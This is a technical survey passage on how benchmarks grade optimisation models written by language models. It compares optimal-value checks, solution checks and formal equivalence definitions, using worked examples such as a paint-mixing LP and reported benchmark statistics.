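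An answer may thus be translated twice. In Song and Cohen's system, the language model writes a small program that converts its own variables into the required output, and the benchmark supplies another that converts the output into the reference's variables. For the paint problem, the prompt could ask for litres. Code that works in units of ten litres would multiply by ten before printing, so the grader would not have to handle the different unit.

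The second translation is part of the grader, so an error in it can affect every answer to that problem. The translation can also hide mistakes in an answer. Suppose a faulty answer to the four-queens puzzle has five queens, two of them in row 1 at columns 1 and 2. The formula gives q₁ = 1 + 2 = 3, as if row 1 had a single queen in column 3. If the queens in rows 2, 3 and 4 are in columns 1, 4 and 2, the grader receives (3, 1, 4, 2), which is a valid solution. The translation needs to check first that each row has exactly one queen.

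Song and Cohen had a language model write the translation programs and then verified each one by hand. They also compared their grader with hand-written tests from an earlier benchmark, CPEval, which supplied 30 of their problems. The grader and the tests almost always agreed on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This agreement makes frequent translation errors unlikely in those 30 problems, but it is little evidence about the other 70, which had no hand-written tests.

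### Filling in the variables that the answer leaves out

Reference models often contain auxiliary variables, which help to state the constraints but mean nothing to the user. A grader that requires a value for each of them would reject correct answers from formulations that don't have them.

Suppose the reference model for the paint problem uses the equation 4x + 3y + s₁ = 120, where s₁ is unused machine time. A correct answer prints x = 8 and y = 16 but no s₁. If the grader treats the missing value as zero, the left side is 80 instead of 120, and the plan appears to break the constraint.

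The remedy is to fix only the printed variables and let the solver find the others. With x = 8 and y = 16 fixed, the solver sets s₁ to 40, and the plan satisfies the equation. For each problem, Song and Cohen choose a subset of the reference model's variables to fix, then use the solver to check whether any values of the rest complete the solution.

The grader should keep the reference model's original objective when the solver fills in values missing from the returned solution. In the example with two machines, a reference might define the finishing time T with the constraints T ≥ 5 and T ≥ 7, one for each machine, and minimise T. Once the assignment of jobs is fixed, minimising T gives T = 7. If the grader asks only for a feasible completion, the solver could return T = 12, which also satisfies both constraints, and the grader would reject an optimal plan.

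The output should also include every decision that the user needs. If the grader fixed only x = 24 in the paint problem, the solver could supply y = 8 itself, and a program that had chosen a different y would pass.

To test optimality, Song and Cohen first check that the reported objective value matches the value the reference model gives for the returned plan. They then add a constraint to the reference model requiring a strictly better objective value, and ask the solver whether any solution remains. For the paint problem, this constraint is 2x + 4y > 80. No feasible plan satisfies it, so 80 is optimal. This method avoids false rejections caused by an outdated or mistyped stored optimum, but the solver has to finish a proof for each new answer, which may be slow on larger problems.

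### What the check misses

The grader checks only one solution, so it can accept a wrong formulation that happens to produce a right answer. Suppose the generated code leaves out the sales limit, y ≤ 16. Every point on the edge from (24, 8) to (0, 20) is then optimal and earns 80. The reference model rejects (0, 20) because the workshop can sell only 16 litres of the second paint, but the code passes if the solver happens to return (24, 8).

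So the verdict on the same faulty code can depend on the solver or its settings. Accepting (24, 8) is reasonable if the workshop owner only needs a plan for today, since the plan is feasible and optimal, but it is a false acceptance if the owner wants to reuse the code next month.

Testing the code on several sets of data, called instances, exposes many such mistakes. Suppose a second instance lowers the sales limit to 5 litres. The true optimum is now 72.5, at (26.25, 5). The faulty code ignores the limit and still returns a plan on the edge between (24, 8) and (0, 20). Every plan on that edge includes at least 8 litres of the second paint, so the reference model rejects whichever one the solver returns.

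The choice of data matters more than the number of instances. Changing the sales limit to 10, 12 or 18 would leave (24, 8) feasible and optimal, so the faulty code could pass all three tests. Only a limit below 8 is certain to expose the mistake. In the item-selection task of Voboril and Szeider, the faulty attempt failed injection on two of three instances, so a benchmark with only the third instance would have missed the fault.

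The code must also read its data from outside instead of containing the numbers. Michailidis and colleagues show the language model one instance and tell it to assume that the program will receive its values under given names. They then run the same code on hidden instances. They had more than one instance for 23 of their problems, with 167 instances in all, and scored the code both on the visible instance and on every instance of a problem:

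| Language model | Correct on the visible instance | Correct on every instance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 and Kimi K2 (each) | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder (each) | 69.6% | 47.8% |

Code from gpt-5.1 passed on the visible instance for 18 problems and on all instances for 14. About one in five of the programs that passed the usual test failed on other data. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that language models often fit their code to the example, for instance by fixing the size of a list or the range of a variable. In the paint problem, code that hard-codes the sales limit as 16 instead of reading it would pass the first instance and fail when the limit drops to 5.

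In a later experiment, they had gpt-5.1 and Kimi K2 generate ten programs per problem in each of the three modelling languages and revise the chosen one. Code that had solved the visible instance failed on a hidden one 79 times. In 38 of these cases the solution was wrong, in 19 the solver found that the generated model had no solution, in 13 the program crashed, and in 9 it exceeded the 30-minute limit. Most of these failures point to faulty code, but a timeout can also come from a correct formulation that is slow to solve.

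*ConstraintLLM* also tests on several instances, and Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide two to five for each of its 140 industrial problems.

Requiring success on every instance also increases the effect of a bad reference. For example, if a correct program is equally likely to label the machines either way, the reference that requires machine 1 to work at least as long as machine 2 would accept its solution to a given instance half the time. With seven instances, about the average for the 23 problems, the program would pass them all only once in 128 attempts. Michailidis and colleagues also define a more lenient score, the average share of instances solved per problem, which would give this program about 50%. A program that succeeds on some instances and fails on others may have a bug, but if all its failed solutions violate the same reference constraint, the author should check whether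 that constraint appears in the problem text.

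## Comparing only the optimal value

Execution accuracy compares only optimal values, so it needs just one stored number per problem, and a benchmark's author does not have to vet a reference model. Zhai, Lawless and colleagues (2025) name NLP4LP, MAMO and IndustryOR as benchmarks that use it in *EquivaMap*. According to Li and Hai, researchers measure progress in this field almost exclusively with execution accuracy.

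The rule accepts every alternative optimum, because all optimal plans have the same value. It also needs no variable mapping, so an answer can use whatever variables it likes. It even accepts this formulation of the paint problem, which has no litres in it:

```
minimise    120a + 40b + 16c
subject to  4a +  b      ≥ 2
            3a + 2b + c  ≥ 4
            a, b, c ≥ 0
```

Here a, b and c are prices for a minute of machine time, a gram of pigment and a litre of permitted sales. Each constraint requires the resources in a litre of paint to cost at least what the litre earns. The lowest total cost is 80, at a = 0, b = 2 and c = 0. This program is the dual of the original LP, and the two always have the same optimal value if either has one. Li and colleagues used such a dual as the expert solution to a task about mixing production technologies. GPT-5.5 formulated the task directly and got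 the same value, but its program took the solver about 236 times as long.

Comparing results with the stored number also catches many mistakes. Of the 6,171 programs that Li and colleagues tested, 4,602 ended with the status "optimal", but 338 of those returned the wrong value. A grader that checked only the status would have accepted all 338.

### Correct models that return another number

Suppose a program for the paint problem works in cents. Its objective is 200x + 400y and its best plans are the same as before, but its optimal value is 8,000, so a grader whose stored optimal value is 80 rejects it. This rejection is false because the problem text mentions euros but its only question is how much of each paint to mix, so a total in euros isn't required. The rejection would be right if the text ended with "Report the total earnings in euros".

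Zhai and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on problems from NLP4LP. They rewrote each formulation in ways that keep the problem the same, then counted how many of the resulting pairs a comparison of optimal values recognised as equivalent:

| Change to the formulation | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|
| Different units or scale | 0 of 193 |
| Slack variables added | 193 of 193 |
| Valid inequalities (constraints that exclude no allowed solution) added | 234 of 234 |
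| Objective replaced by a new variable equal to it | 232 of 232 |
| Variables written digit by digit | 167 of 167 |
| Variables split into a difference of two | 192 of 192 |

The paper's discussion lists valid inequalities and split variables among the failures, but its tables report complete success. The tables are consistent with the mathematics. A constraint that excludes no allowed solution can't change the optimal value.

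Changing the units of the variables consistently leaves the optimal value unchanged, as the paint answer in tens of litres shows, so the rewriting behind the 0 of 193 result must have changed the scale of the objective in every pair. A check that compares only optimal values rejects such pairs by definition. The result demonstrates this weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often language models rescale an objective.

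Li and Hai prove that multiplying the objective by a positive number never changes which solutions are optimal. They doubled the objective in 326 correct formulations, and only about 5% kept their optimal value, presumably because that value was zero. A grader that compared only optimal values would reject the other 95%, although their optimal solutions are still correct.

Signs cause a similar problem. Some solver interfaces only minimise, so a program has to maximise 2x + 4y by minimising −2x − 4y, and the solver reports −80. *OptArgus* treats this as a standard, equivalent way to write the problem. The workshop earns money, so a program that prints earnings of −80 is wrong. But many programs flip the sign back before printing, and a grader that reads the value from the solver instead of the printout would reject them even though their output is correct.

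Suppose the text also says that the workshop pays 30 euros in rent. The rent doesn't depend on the plan, so a modeller may leave it out of the objective. The code then returns 80, while a reference that subtracts the rent gives 50. The code's answer is wrong if the text asks for the profit, but if it asks only for the best mix, the rejection is false, because both formulations have the same optimal plans. Li and Hai regard a rescaled objective as harmless but count a spurious constant as an error, although neither changes the best plan.

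Rounding can also cause false rejections when the optimal value isn't a whole number. If the sales limit falls to 5 litres, the paint problem's optimum is 72.5, and a program that prints whole euros may print 72. This 0.7% difference is far larger than the usual tolerances, 10⁻⁶ for Li and colleagues and 10⁻⁴ for Li and Hai. Since the problem doesn't specify a precision, rejecting 72 would be a mistake. Both studies avoid this by taking the value from the solver, but that practice causes the trouble with signs.

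Some graders measure the distance between the two values instead of giving a pass or fail, but this makes mismatches in units look worse. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) uses the relative gap, which is the difference divided by the correct value. For the paint problem, the correct answer in cents has a gap of 9,900% and the correct answer of −80 has a gap of 200%. A wrong formulation that omits the pigment limit returns 100, a gap of only 25%. The paper also proposes a root mean squared error, which squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. With nine exact answers and one correct answer in cents, this error is about 2,500.

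The best evidence on how often value comparison rejects correct answers in practice comes from the expert labels in *OptArgus*. Thirteen language models each answered 484 word problems, and the experts judged 4,208 of the 6,292 answers fully correct. By their counts, all 4,208 also returned the stored value, so value comparison falsely rejected none of them. This is reassuring, but the experts had kept only problems with unambiguous text and a correct reference answer. They also judged each answer against that reference, so they may have marked a correct total as an error because it was in cents rather than dollars.

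Li and Hai compared the published answers in NL4OPT, a public benchmark, with the optimal values of its annotated formulations. In 18 of 207 problems, the published answer did not match the optimum, whether variables could take fractional values or only whole numbers. Where the annotation is right, grading against the published answer causes false rejections.

### Right numbers from wrong models

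The paint problem's value stays at 80 without the machine-time limit, 4x + 3y ≤ 120, and it also stays there without the sales limit, or without both:

```
maximise    2x + 4y
subject to  x + 2y ≤ 40
            x, y ≥ 0
```

A grader that compares only values still accepts the answer, although two of the three limits are missing. In the dual, machine time and sales have a price of zero and pigment has a price of 2 euros per gram, so the 40 grams of pigment account for the whole optimal value of 80 euros. In any LP, removing the constraints that have a price of zero in one optimal dual solution leaves the optimal value unchanged.

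Li and Hai measured how often comparing only the optimal value misses an error. They took correct formulations and inserted one error at a time. Of the 5,545 faulty formulations, 1,321 (23.8%) still gave the correct optimal value. By error type, the share was 42% when they deleted a constraint, 5% when they reversed an inequality and 1% when they swapped maximising for minimising.

Zhai and colleagues also deleted constraints, but value comparison detected the change in all 173 of their cases, probably because they deleted only constraints that were tight at the optimum, the ones most likely to affect the value. Deleting a tight constraint can still leave the value unchanged, as with the machine-time limit, which is tight at (24, 8). The constraints a language model forgets need not be tight, so the 42% is probably closer to what would happen in a benchmark.

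Comparing optimal values is almost useless when a problem has no objective. Zhai and colleagues took 229 pairs of unrelated problems and replaced every objective with zero. Value comparison accepted all 229 pairs because both optimal values in each pair were zero. This would matter for puzzle collections such as DCP-Bench-Open, where most problems have no objective.

Language models also make errors of this kind on their own. In the *OptArgus* data, 4,788 answers returned the stored value, and the experts judged 580 of them (12.1%) to be wrong. The share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, an older model fine-tuned for optimisation. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of all wrong answers that returned the stored value, was 27.8% (580 of 2,084).

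These errors can change which language model looks best. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, another fine-tuned model, matched the optimal value most often of the thirteen models (90.3%) but ranked seventh for fully correct answers (71.9%). Kimi-K2.5 ranked second for value matches (88.6%) and first for fully correct answers (85.1%).

The experts applied a strict standard, counting it as an error if an answer weakened "exactly two" to "at most two", or allowed fractions where the problem required whole numbers, even if the optimum stayed the same. A user who needs only today's plan might not mind such errors.

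Other errors are harder to excuse. Li and Hai examined 155 formulations that had the right value but failed their tests, and found real defects in 36 of them. In some, an equation had replaced an inequality, so the problem became infeasible when the requirement was relaxed. A similar error in the paint problem would be to replace x + 2y ≤ 40 with x + 2y = 40, which still gives 80. But if the workshop buys 60 grams of pigment, the other limits allow it to use only 50. Under the correct formulation it earns 100 euros, while the faulty one has no feasible solution.

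A matching value therefore shows only that two formulations have the same optimal value on one set of data. *ORGEval* objects to execution accuracy on these grounds, because a formulation should be correct for all the data it may receive. A mismatch is stronger evidence, because a formulation with a different optimal value cannot be correct if the stored value is right and both sides use the same conventions.

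### Adjusting the number before comparing it

A grader can correct for differences in convention before comparing values, but each correction makes it accept more numbers, including some that wrong formulations return.

Correcting for the objective's sense is the safest option. If the answer minimises and the reference maximises, the grader reverses the sign of the returned value, so −80 becomes 80. A program that wrongly minimises 2x + 4y returns 0 and still fails. Comparing absolute values is simpler but riskier. If the rent is 160 euros, the workshop's best possible result is a loss of 80 euros. A formulation that omits the rent reports a profit of 80 euros, which the grader would wrongly accept.

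Differences in units need a tighter rule. If the grader allowed any positive scaling factor, it would accept every positive number as a rescaled 80. Allowing only powers of ten is still risky, because a program with the limits wrongly entered as 1,200 minutes, 400 grams and 160 litres returns 800, with a plan ten times too large for the workshop. Converting a total is safer when the answer includes its unit, for example "8,000 cents".

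Constant terms in the objective can be treated similarly. If the text mentions a rent of 30 euros, the grader could accept both 80 (the profit before rent) and 50 (the profit after rent), but only if the question asks for the plan and not the profit. Allowing an arbitrary constant would again make every number acceptable.

Taking the unrounded value from the solver is a better way to handle rounding than loosening the tolerance. With a sales limit of 5 litres, the optimum is 72.5 if the workshop can sell fractions of a litre and 72 if it sells only full tins. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding to whole euros would also accept a formulation that wrongly requires full tins.

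No study here measures how many false rejections these corrections would prevent in ordinary use. The corrections cover all the mismatches described above except wrong stored answers. A benchmark's author can avoid most of these mismatches by stating the convention in the prompt, such as "Print the profit in euros, after rent, to two decimal places", but the score then depends partly on whether the language model follows that instruction. If the benchmark has a reference model, the grader can instead use it to recompute the objective from the returned plan, which removes mismatches in the total's unit, sign, constant and precision.

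## What it means for two formulations to be equivalent

A grader that compares whole formulations needs a rule for which differences from the reference model are harmless. Researchers have proposed several definitions of equivalence that treat ordinary modelling choices differently, so a correct formulation that, for example, adds a variable or states the objective in cents instead of dollars can pass under one definition and fail under another.

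### The definitions, from strict to loose

Let R be the reference model and C the formulation in the answer. Their feasible sets are F(R) and F(C), their objectives are f and g, their sets of optimal solutions are O(R) and O(C), and their optimal values are val(R) and val(C). The variable mapping φ turns a solution of C into values for R's variables. For the paint answer that measures in tens of litres, φ(u, v) = (10u, 10v).

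The strictest definition requires identical declarations, where a declaration is the objective or a single constraint. Zhai and colleagues give the formula for canonical accuracy, the score based on this idea:

1 − min(extra + missing, n) / n.

Here n is the number of declarations in the reference, "extra" counts the answer's declarations that match nothing in the reference, and "missing" counts the reference's declarations that match nothing in the answer. Any score below 100% means "not equivalent". The paint problem has four declarations, not counting x, y ≥ 0. If an answer states the objective in cents, one declaration is extra and one is missing, so it scores 50%. Taken literally, the rule also rejects an answer that calls the litres p and q instead of x and y. A grader that compares coefficients by position ignores the names but rejects an answer that lists the variables in another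 order.

Isomorphism, the definition that *ORGEval* uses for grading, allows new names and any order. Write the reference's objective coefficients as a vector c, its constraint coefficients as a matrix A and its limits as a vector b. The answer is isomorphic to the reference if its own coefficients are

P₁c, P₂AP₁ᵀ and P₂b,

where P₁ reorders the variables and P₂ reorders the constraints. Each variable keeps its type and each constraint keeps its ≤, = or ≥ sign. Nothing else may change. An answer that divides the pigment limit by two, giving 0.5x + y ≤ 20, fails.

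A definition based on feasible sets ignores how the constraints look and asks which plans they allow:

φ(F(C)) = F(R).

Whether two formulations count as equivalent depends on which mappings the definition permits. Zhu and Xu let φ reorder the variables, replace a yes-or-no variable x by 1 − x, or change the sign of a variable that can take any value. They don't allow multiplying by ten, so their method finds no mapping for the answer in tens of litres and returns "unknown". Allowing every one-to-one mapping would be too permissive, because two unrelated puzzles with five feasible solutions each would then match. The mapping has to preserve what the variables stand for, which a formula can't fully capture.

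If the answer has additional variables, the two feasible sets have different dimensions. A projection π discards the additional variables, and the definition becomes

π(F(C)) = F(R).

Suppose the answer writes the machine-time limit as 4x + 3y + s₁ = 120, with s₁ ≥ 0. Then π(x, y, s₁) = (x, y). To prove equality, Zhu and Xu use a second mapping σ that restores the discarded variable, here σ(x, y) = (x, y, 120 − 4x − 3y). Equality follows if π takes every feasible plan of C to a feasible plan of R, σ takes every feasible plan of R to a feasible plan of C, and applying σ and then π returns the original plan.

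The neighbouring field of constraint programming has a similar definition. According to *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models to CP/SMT/ILP/PB/SAT solvers with CPMpy* (2026), one model reformulates another if they are equivalent on the original variables. For example, min(x, y, z) ≤ 10 may become min(x, y, z) = m with m ≤ 10, where m is a new variable. The original variables don't have to uniquely determine the values of the new ones.

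None of these feasible-set definitions looks at the objective. Another relation requires the objectives to rank plans in the same order. If both formulations maximise, then for all feasible plans p and q of C,

g(p) ≥ g(q) exactly when f(φ(p)) ≥ f(φ(q)).

This holds whenever g = αf + β for some α > 0, so the objective can be in cents or leave out a fixed rent.

A definition based on optimal solutions requires only the best plans to agree:

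φ(O(C)) = O(R).

Zhu and Xu also require φ to match the optimal solutions one to one.

Quasi-Karp equivalence, which Zhai and colleagues introduced, is looser still:

if p ∈ O(C), then φ(p) ∈ O(R).

φ must map every optimum of the answer to an optimum of the reference, but the reference may have other optima that no optimum of the answer maps to. Finding φ and computing it must both take polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The name comes from Karp reductions, which translate one yes-or-no problem into another.

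Quasi-Karp equivalence concerns one set of data. An older definition by Audet, Hansen and co-workers requires the same condition to hold for every set of data. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) calls this an Audet reformulation. The definition also allows the data to change form, so an answer could use profits per ten litres where the reference uses profits per litre.

*ORGEval* defines a related notion, model-lossless-reduction. Both formulations must accept the same data, and a single mapping must work for all of it. Whenever C is feasible and has a finite optimum, R must be feasible and have one too, and the mapping must turn each optimum of C into an optimum of R. Whenever C is infeasible or unbounded, R must also be either infeasible or unbounded. The definition sets no time limit on the mapping.

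Finally, execution accuracy requires only that val(C) = val(R).

The definitions that rely on a mapping can be met trivially when the reference problem is easy to solve. A computer can solve the paint problem quickly, so φ could ignore the answer it is given and always return (8, 16). Every feasible formulation with a finite optimum would then be Quasi-Karp equivalent to the reference, even if it described an unrelated problem. Zhai and colleagues say that their definition is meaningful only for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. But LPs, which are not NP-hard, make up between a quarter and two-fifths of the pairs in each group of their test data. In practice they ask for a linear mapping based on descriptions of the variables, which makes a trivial φ unlikely, though the formal definition still allows it.

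### Why they do not form a ladder

It would be convenient if each definition implied all the looser ones, because a grader could then report how far down the list an answer first passes. Zhu and Xu show with small examples that this is impossible:

| What the two formulations share | Where they differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Order of plans | Both allow 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but one minimises x and the other maximises it |
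| Order of plans | Optimal value | The feasible sets match, but one objective is twice the other plus 1 |
| Optimal value | Optimal solutions | Both require x to be 0 or 1, but one minimises x and the other 1 − x |
| Optimal solutions | Feasible set | Both minimise x, but one allows 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the other only x = 0 |

The examples form a circle, so no ranking from strict to loose can contain all four properties.

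The pair that minimises x and 1 − x also shows that equivalence depends on the mapping. The optimal solutions are x = 0 and x = 1, which differ if φ leaves x unchanged. With φ(x) = 1 − x, the two formulations match on everything in the table.

Isomorphic formulations are also equivalent under every looser relation, once φ puts the variables in the same order. If two formulations have equal feasible sets and rank plans in the same order, their optimal solutions match. If a plan p is optimal in C, every competitor of φ(p) in R corresponds to a plan in C that is no better than p. Because the order is the same, that competitor is no better than φ(p).

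Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, prove the same result and build their test on it. They call two formulations equivalent if a mapping takes the optimal solutions of one onto those of the other, but they test for equal feasible sets and the same order, which is a stronger requirement. One of their examples falls in between. A workshop makes x desks and y bookshelves:

```
maximise    50x + 30y
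subject to  x + y ≤ 100    (machine hours)
                y ≤ 70     (sales)
            x, y ≥ 0
```

Desks earn more and take the same time, so the optimum is 100 desks and no bookshelves, with or without the sales limit. An answer that omits the limit therefore meets their definition, but their test reports a mismatch. The test result is more useful here because, if bookshelves earned 60 dollars, the optimum without the limit would be 100 bookshelves, and the workshop can sell only 70.

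### Eight hard cases

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see on common changes to a formulation. In each of these cases the answer contains the change and the reference doesn't:

- **Renamed variables.** The answer to the paint problem uses p and q instead of x and y.
- **Slack variable.** It writes machine time as 4x + 3y + s₁ = 120.
- **Rescaled objective.** It maximises 200x + 400y, in cents.
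- **Cutting plane.** Suppose the workshop sells only full tins, each tin of either paint uses 2 grams of pigment, and there are 41 grams. The reference has 2x + 2y ≤ 41. The answer adds x + y ≤ 20, which excludes fractional plans such as (20.5, 0) but no plan with whole tins.
- **Redundant constraint.** It adds x ≤ 30, which the machine-time limit already implies.
- **Symmetry breaking.** Two identical machines share jobs of 5, 4 and 3 hours, and the answer requires machine 1 to work at least as long as machine 2.
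- **Tour encodings.** The reference and the answer use two different classic formulations of the travelling salesman problem.
- **Forgotten limit.** The answer to the desk problem omits the sales limit. This is the only wrong formulation of the eight.

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city once and return to the start by the shortest route. Both classic formulations have a yes-or-no variable xᵢⱼ for each leg from city i to city j, and require exactly one leg into and one leg out of every city. Those rules alone would allow six cities to split into two loops of three. The formulations prevent this in different ways.

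The Dantzig–Fulkerson–Johnson formulation (DFJ) limits every smaller group of cities: a group of k cities may have at most k − 1 legs inside it. With 20 cities, that means more than a million constraints. The Miller–Tucker–Zemlin formulation (MTZ) gives each city a position number uᵢ and makes the number rise along the route. For n cities and any two different cities i and j other than the start,

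uᵢ − uⱼ + n·xᵢⱼ ≤ n − 1.

If the route goes from i to j, then xᵢⱼ = 1 and uⱼ must exceed uᵢ by at least 1, so no loop can miss the start. With 20 cities there are only 342 of these constraints. Robbins and colleagues point out that dropping the position numbers u turns any optimal MTZ solution into an optimal DFJ solution.

The table gives each definition's verdict when φ is the obvious mapping, which keeps the variables that the formulations have in common and drops any others:

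| Definition | Renamed | Slack | Rescaled | Cut | Redundant | Symmetry | Tour | Forgotten limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical declarations | depends | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Isomorphism | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Equal feasible sets, same variables | yes | n/a | yes | yes | yes | no | n/a | no |
| Equal feasible sets after projection | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
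| Same order of plans | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same optimal solutions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Quasi-Karp equivalence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model-lossless-reduction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Equal optimal value | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Depends" means that the verdict depends on whether the grader counts names, and "n/a" means that the definition can't compare formulations with different numbers of variables. For the tour, the grader compares only the routes in the optimal solutions. If the grader also required a one-to-one match, MTZ could fail, because several sets of position numbers can describe the same route unless the formulation bounds those numbers tightly.

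Isomorphism rejects six of the seven correct formulations. The order of plans accepts every formulation because it does not check which plans the constraints allow, so it is useful only alongside another relation. Equality of optimal values wrongly accepts one formulation and wrongly rejects one.

Only model-lossless-reduction is right in all eight cases. It catches the forgotten limit because the mapping must work for all data, including data in which bookshelves earn more than desks. It can still reject a correct answer. The dual of the paint problem, which sets prices for minutes, grams and permitted sales, is a good answer if someone asks only for the maximum earnings. But if the workshop has 38 grams of pigment instead of 40, the optimal plans change while the optimal prices stay the same, so no single mapping can recover the plans from the prices. The definition therefore rejects the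 dual, whereas a comparison of optimal values accepts it.

The phrase "all data" also needs care, because the problem text may limit which data can occur. Robbins and colleagues found five invalid constraints among those that EvoCut, a system based on language models, had proposed for speeding up solvers. They also found four reformulations from another study that were wrong or omitted a necessary assumption. One of the five EvoCut constraints bans three-city loops through the first city. It is a valid cutting plane for four or more cities, because it excludes no complete tour, but with exactly three cities the tour is itself such a loop and the constraint removes it. Whether a grader should reject the constraint depends on the problem text. If the text describes a courier who always has at least ten stops, rejecting the formulation because it fails on three cities would be a false rejection.

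### The symmetry-breaking case

Definitions of equivalence that otherwise look alike give different results when a formulation adds a symmetry-breaking constraint. There are eight ways to assign three jobs to two machines. Requiring machine 1 to work at least as long as machine 2 leaves four of them, including only one of the two optimal plans, the one with the four-hour and three-hour jobs on machine 1. The feasible sets with and without the constraint therefore cannot be matched one to one, and neither can the sets of optimal solutions.

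The answer still returns an optimal schedule. Zhai and colleagues designed Quasi-Karp equivalence for cases like this, so that a formulation can exclude some optimal solutions and still count as equivalent if it keeps at least one.

That makes the definition directional. If the answer has the extra constraint, its optimum is also optimal in the reference. But if only the reference has it, an equivalence test that uses the obvious mapping can wrongly reject the answer, just as a grader checking a returned solution can when the reference is too strict.

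A mapping φ that swaps the machine labels whenever machine 2 works longer avoids this problem, because it turns every optimum of the answer into an optimum of the reference. The swap is quick to compute, so under the letter of the definition the two formulations are Quasi-Karp equivalent in both directions. But this φ is not a simple translation of variables, so a grader that considers only such translations would miss it.

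The dispute is older than language models. *Reformulations in Mathematical Programming* (Liberti, 2008) discusses a definition by Sherali that requires the feasible sets to match one-to-one and the new objective to be a monotonic function of the original. Liberti considers this too strict because it excludes many useful transformations. The Audet definition avoids that problem, but Liberti objects that it need not preserve the number of optimal solutions and that polynomial time can still be too slow in practice. Liberti's own scheme has separate categories, and slides from a talk Liberti gave that year list symmetry breaking as an example of a "narrowing". A grader with such a category could accept an answer that adds symmetry breaking without calling it fully equivalent.

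### When a strict definition is fair

*ORGEval* defends the strict definition by arguing that a formulation should follow the problem text. It treats a model with added slack variables as a different formulation because they alter the direct physical meaning in the description, even though they may leave the optimal solution unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this definition is stricter than normal practice in operations research.

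The paper also defends isomorphism on practical grounds. It says that model-lossless-reduction captures the essence of equivalence but is often intractable to verify. Isomorphism is easier to test, doesn't require solving anything and implies lossless reduction in both directions. That implication is a good reason to trust an acceptance, but not a rejection, which shows only that the coefficients don't match. By the paper's broader definition, an answer with slack variables is correct, so rejecting it is a false rejection.

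The argument from physical meaning is also weak for slack variables. A workshop manager may want to know s₁, the unused machine time. And the simplex method needs constraints written as equations, as Liberti notes, so a solver that uses it has to make the same change to the formulation that the grader accepts.

The argument is stronger when the text prescribes a formulation. *ORGEval*'s benchmark, Bench4Opt, describes each problem in two ways. For a cargo-loading problem, the structured version defines a variable x[i] that is 1 if item i is loaded, then describes the objective and the constraint. The concise version gives only the goal, the weight limit, the data and the fact that including an item is a yes-or-no decision. A language model that departs from the structured version has arguably ignored instructions, but one that picks its own variables for the concise version hasn't.

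All eight language models that *ORGEval* tested scored lower on the less structured descriptions, by about 10 to 17 percentage points. Part of this gap probably reflects real mistakes, because a vaguer description leaves more room for them. It also leaves more room for correct formulations that differ from the reference, and an isomorphism test can't distinguish these from mistakes.

Requiring a specific formulation can be fair, for example in teaching. If an exercise is to write the DFJ formulation, a correct MTZ formulation doesn't answer the question. The requirement can also be fair when a benchmark is meant to measure whether a language model can translate a text sentence by sentence, as long as the prompt states that this is the task.

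Auditability also matters. A reviewer can check a formulation faster if each rule in the text corresponds to one constraint, and a planner who needs to change the sales limit can find it. A formulation that writes a whole number digit by digit, as d₀ + 10d₁ + 100d₂ + …, is correct, but few companies would want to maintain it. Even so, isomorphism is a crude measure of readability, because a test for it rejects a formulation with one redundant, clearly labelled constraint as well as one written in digits.

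Solving speed also matters to users, and *ORGEval* mentions differences in formulation strength as a reason for its rule. DFJ is stronger than MTZ, meaning it allows fewer fractional solutions when the variables don't have to be whole numbers. A solver can also add DFJ's many constraints only as it needs them, so DFJ can be efficient despite its size. But similarity to the reference is a poor proxy for speed. An isomorphism test rejects cutting planes and symmetry-breaking constraints, which are added to speed up solving, unless the reference has them too. If speed is part of the task, the grader can measure running time on realistic data.

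A strict standard of equivalence is unfair when the user wants a correct plan or a reusable program and the text doesn't specify a representation, as is the case in most word problems. If readability also matters, a benchmark can score it separately, so that a correct but unusual answer loses marks only for style.

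## Automated equivalence checkers and how often they reject correct models

To use any of these definitions, a benchmark needs a program that can apply it to thousands of answers. Most existing programs reject any answer they can't match to the reference model, so their false rejection rates depend on how many kinds of rewriting they can handle. Their published scores also reflect which kinds the test included.

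### Matching declarations

The oldest method is canonical accuracy, which the NL4Opt competition used to count identical declarations. When Zhai and colleagues tried it on their 1,211 pairs of equivalent formulations from NLP4LP, it recognised none as equivalent. Besides rewriting each formulation, they had renamed every variable and shuffled the constraints to prevent methods from matching variables by position. Renaming alone makes an exact text comparison fail, so the result is little evidence of how the method handles slack variables or the other rewritings.

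Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran their own version, which they describe as exact character-level matching, on 243 pairs that differed only in the names of variables and parameters. It accepted 224, so it presumably aligned the names first. But it accepted none of the 243 pairs in which the objective had a different scale.

Declaration matching did reject all 631 of Zhai and colleagues' non-equivalent pairs. This is no achievement, since it rejected everything else too.

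### Comparing graphs

*ORGEval* ignores names and order by turning each formulation into a graph. Each variable and constraint becomes a node, and a line labelled with the coefficient joins each variable to every constraint that contains it. The graph for the paint problem has two variable nodes and three constraint nodes. The lines from x and y to the machine-time limit are labelled 4 and 3, respectively.

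The program then compares two graphs by colour refinement, also called the Weisfeiler-Lehman test:

1. Give each variable node a colour that depends on its objective coefficient and its type, and each constraint node a colour that depends on its limit and its ≤, = or ≥ sign.
2. Give every node a new colour based on its old one, the colours of its neighbours and the coefficients on the lines between them.
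3. Repeat until further rounds no longer separate any nodes.
4. Compare the two final collections of colours.

In the paint problem, all five nodes have different colours from the start, because the objective coefficients are 2 and 4 and the limits are 120, 40 and 16. An answer that names the variables p and q and lists the constraints in another order gets the same colours. An answer that divides both sides of the pigment constraint by two starts with a node for 20 instead of 40, so the program rejects it.

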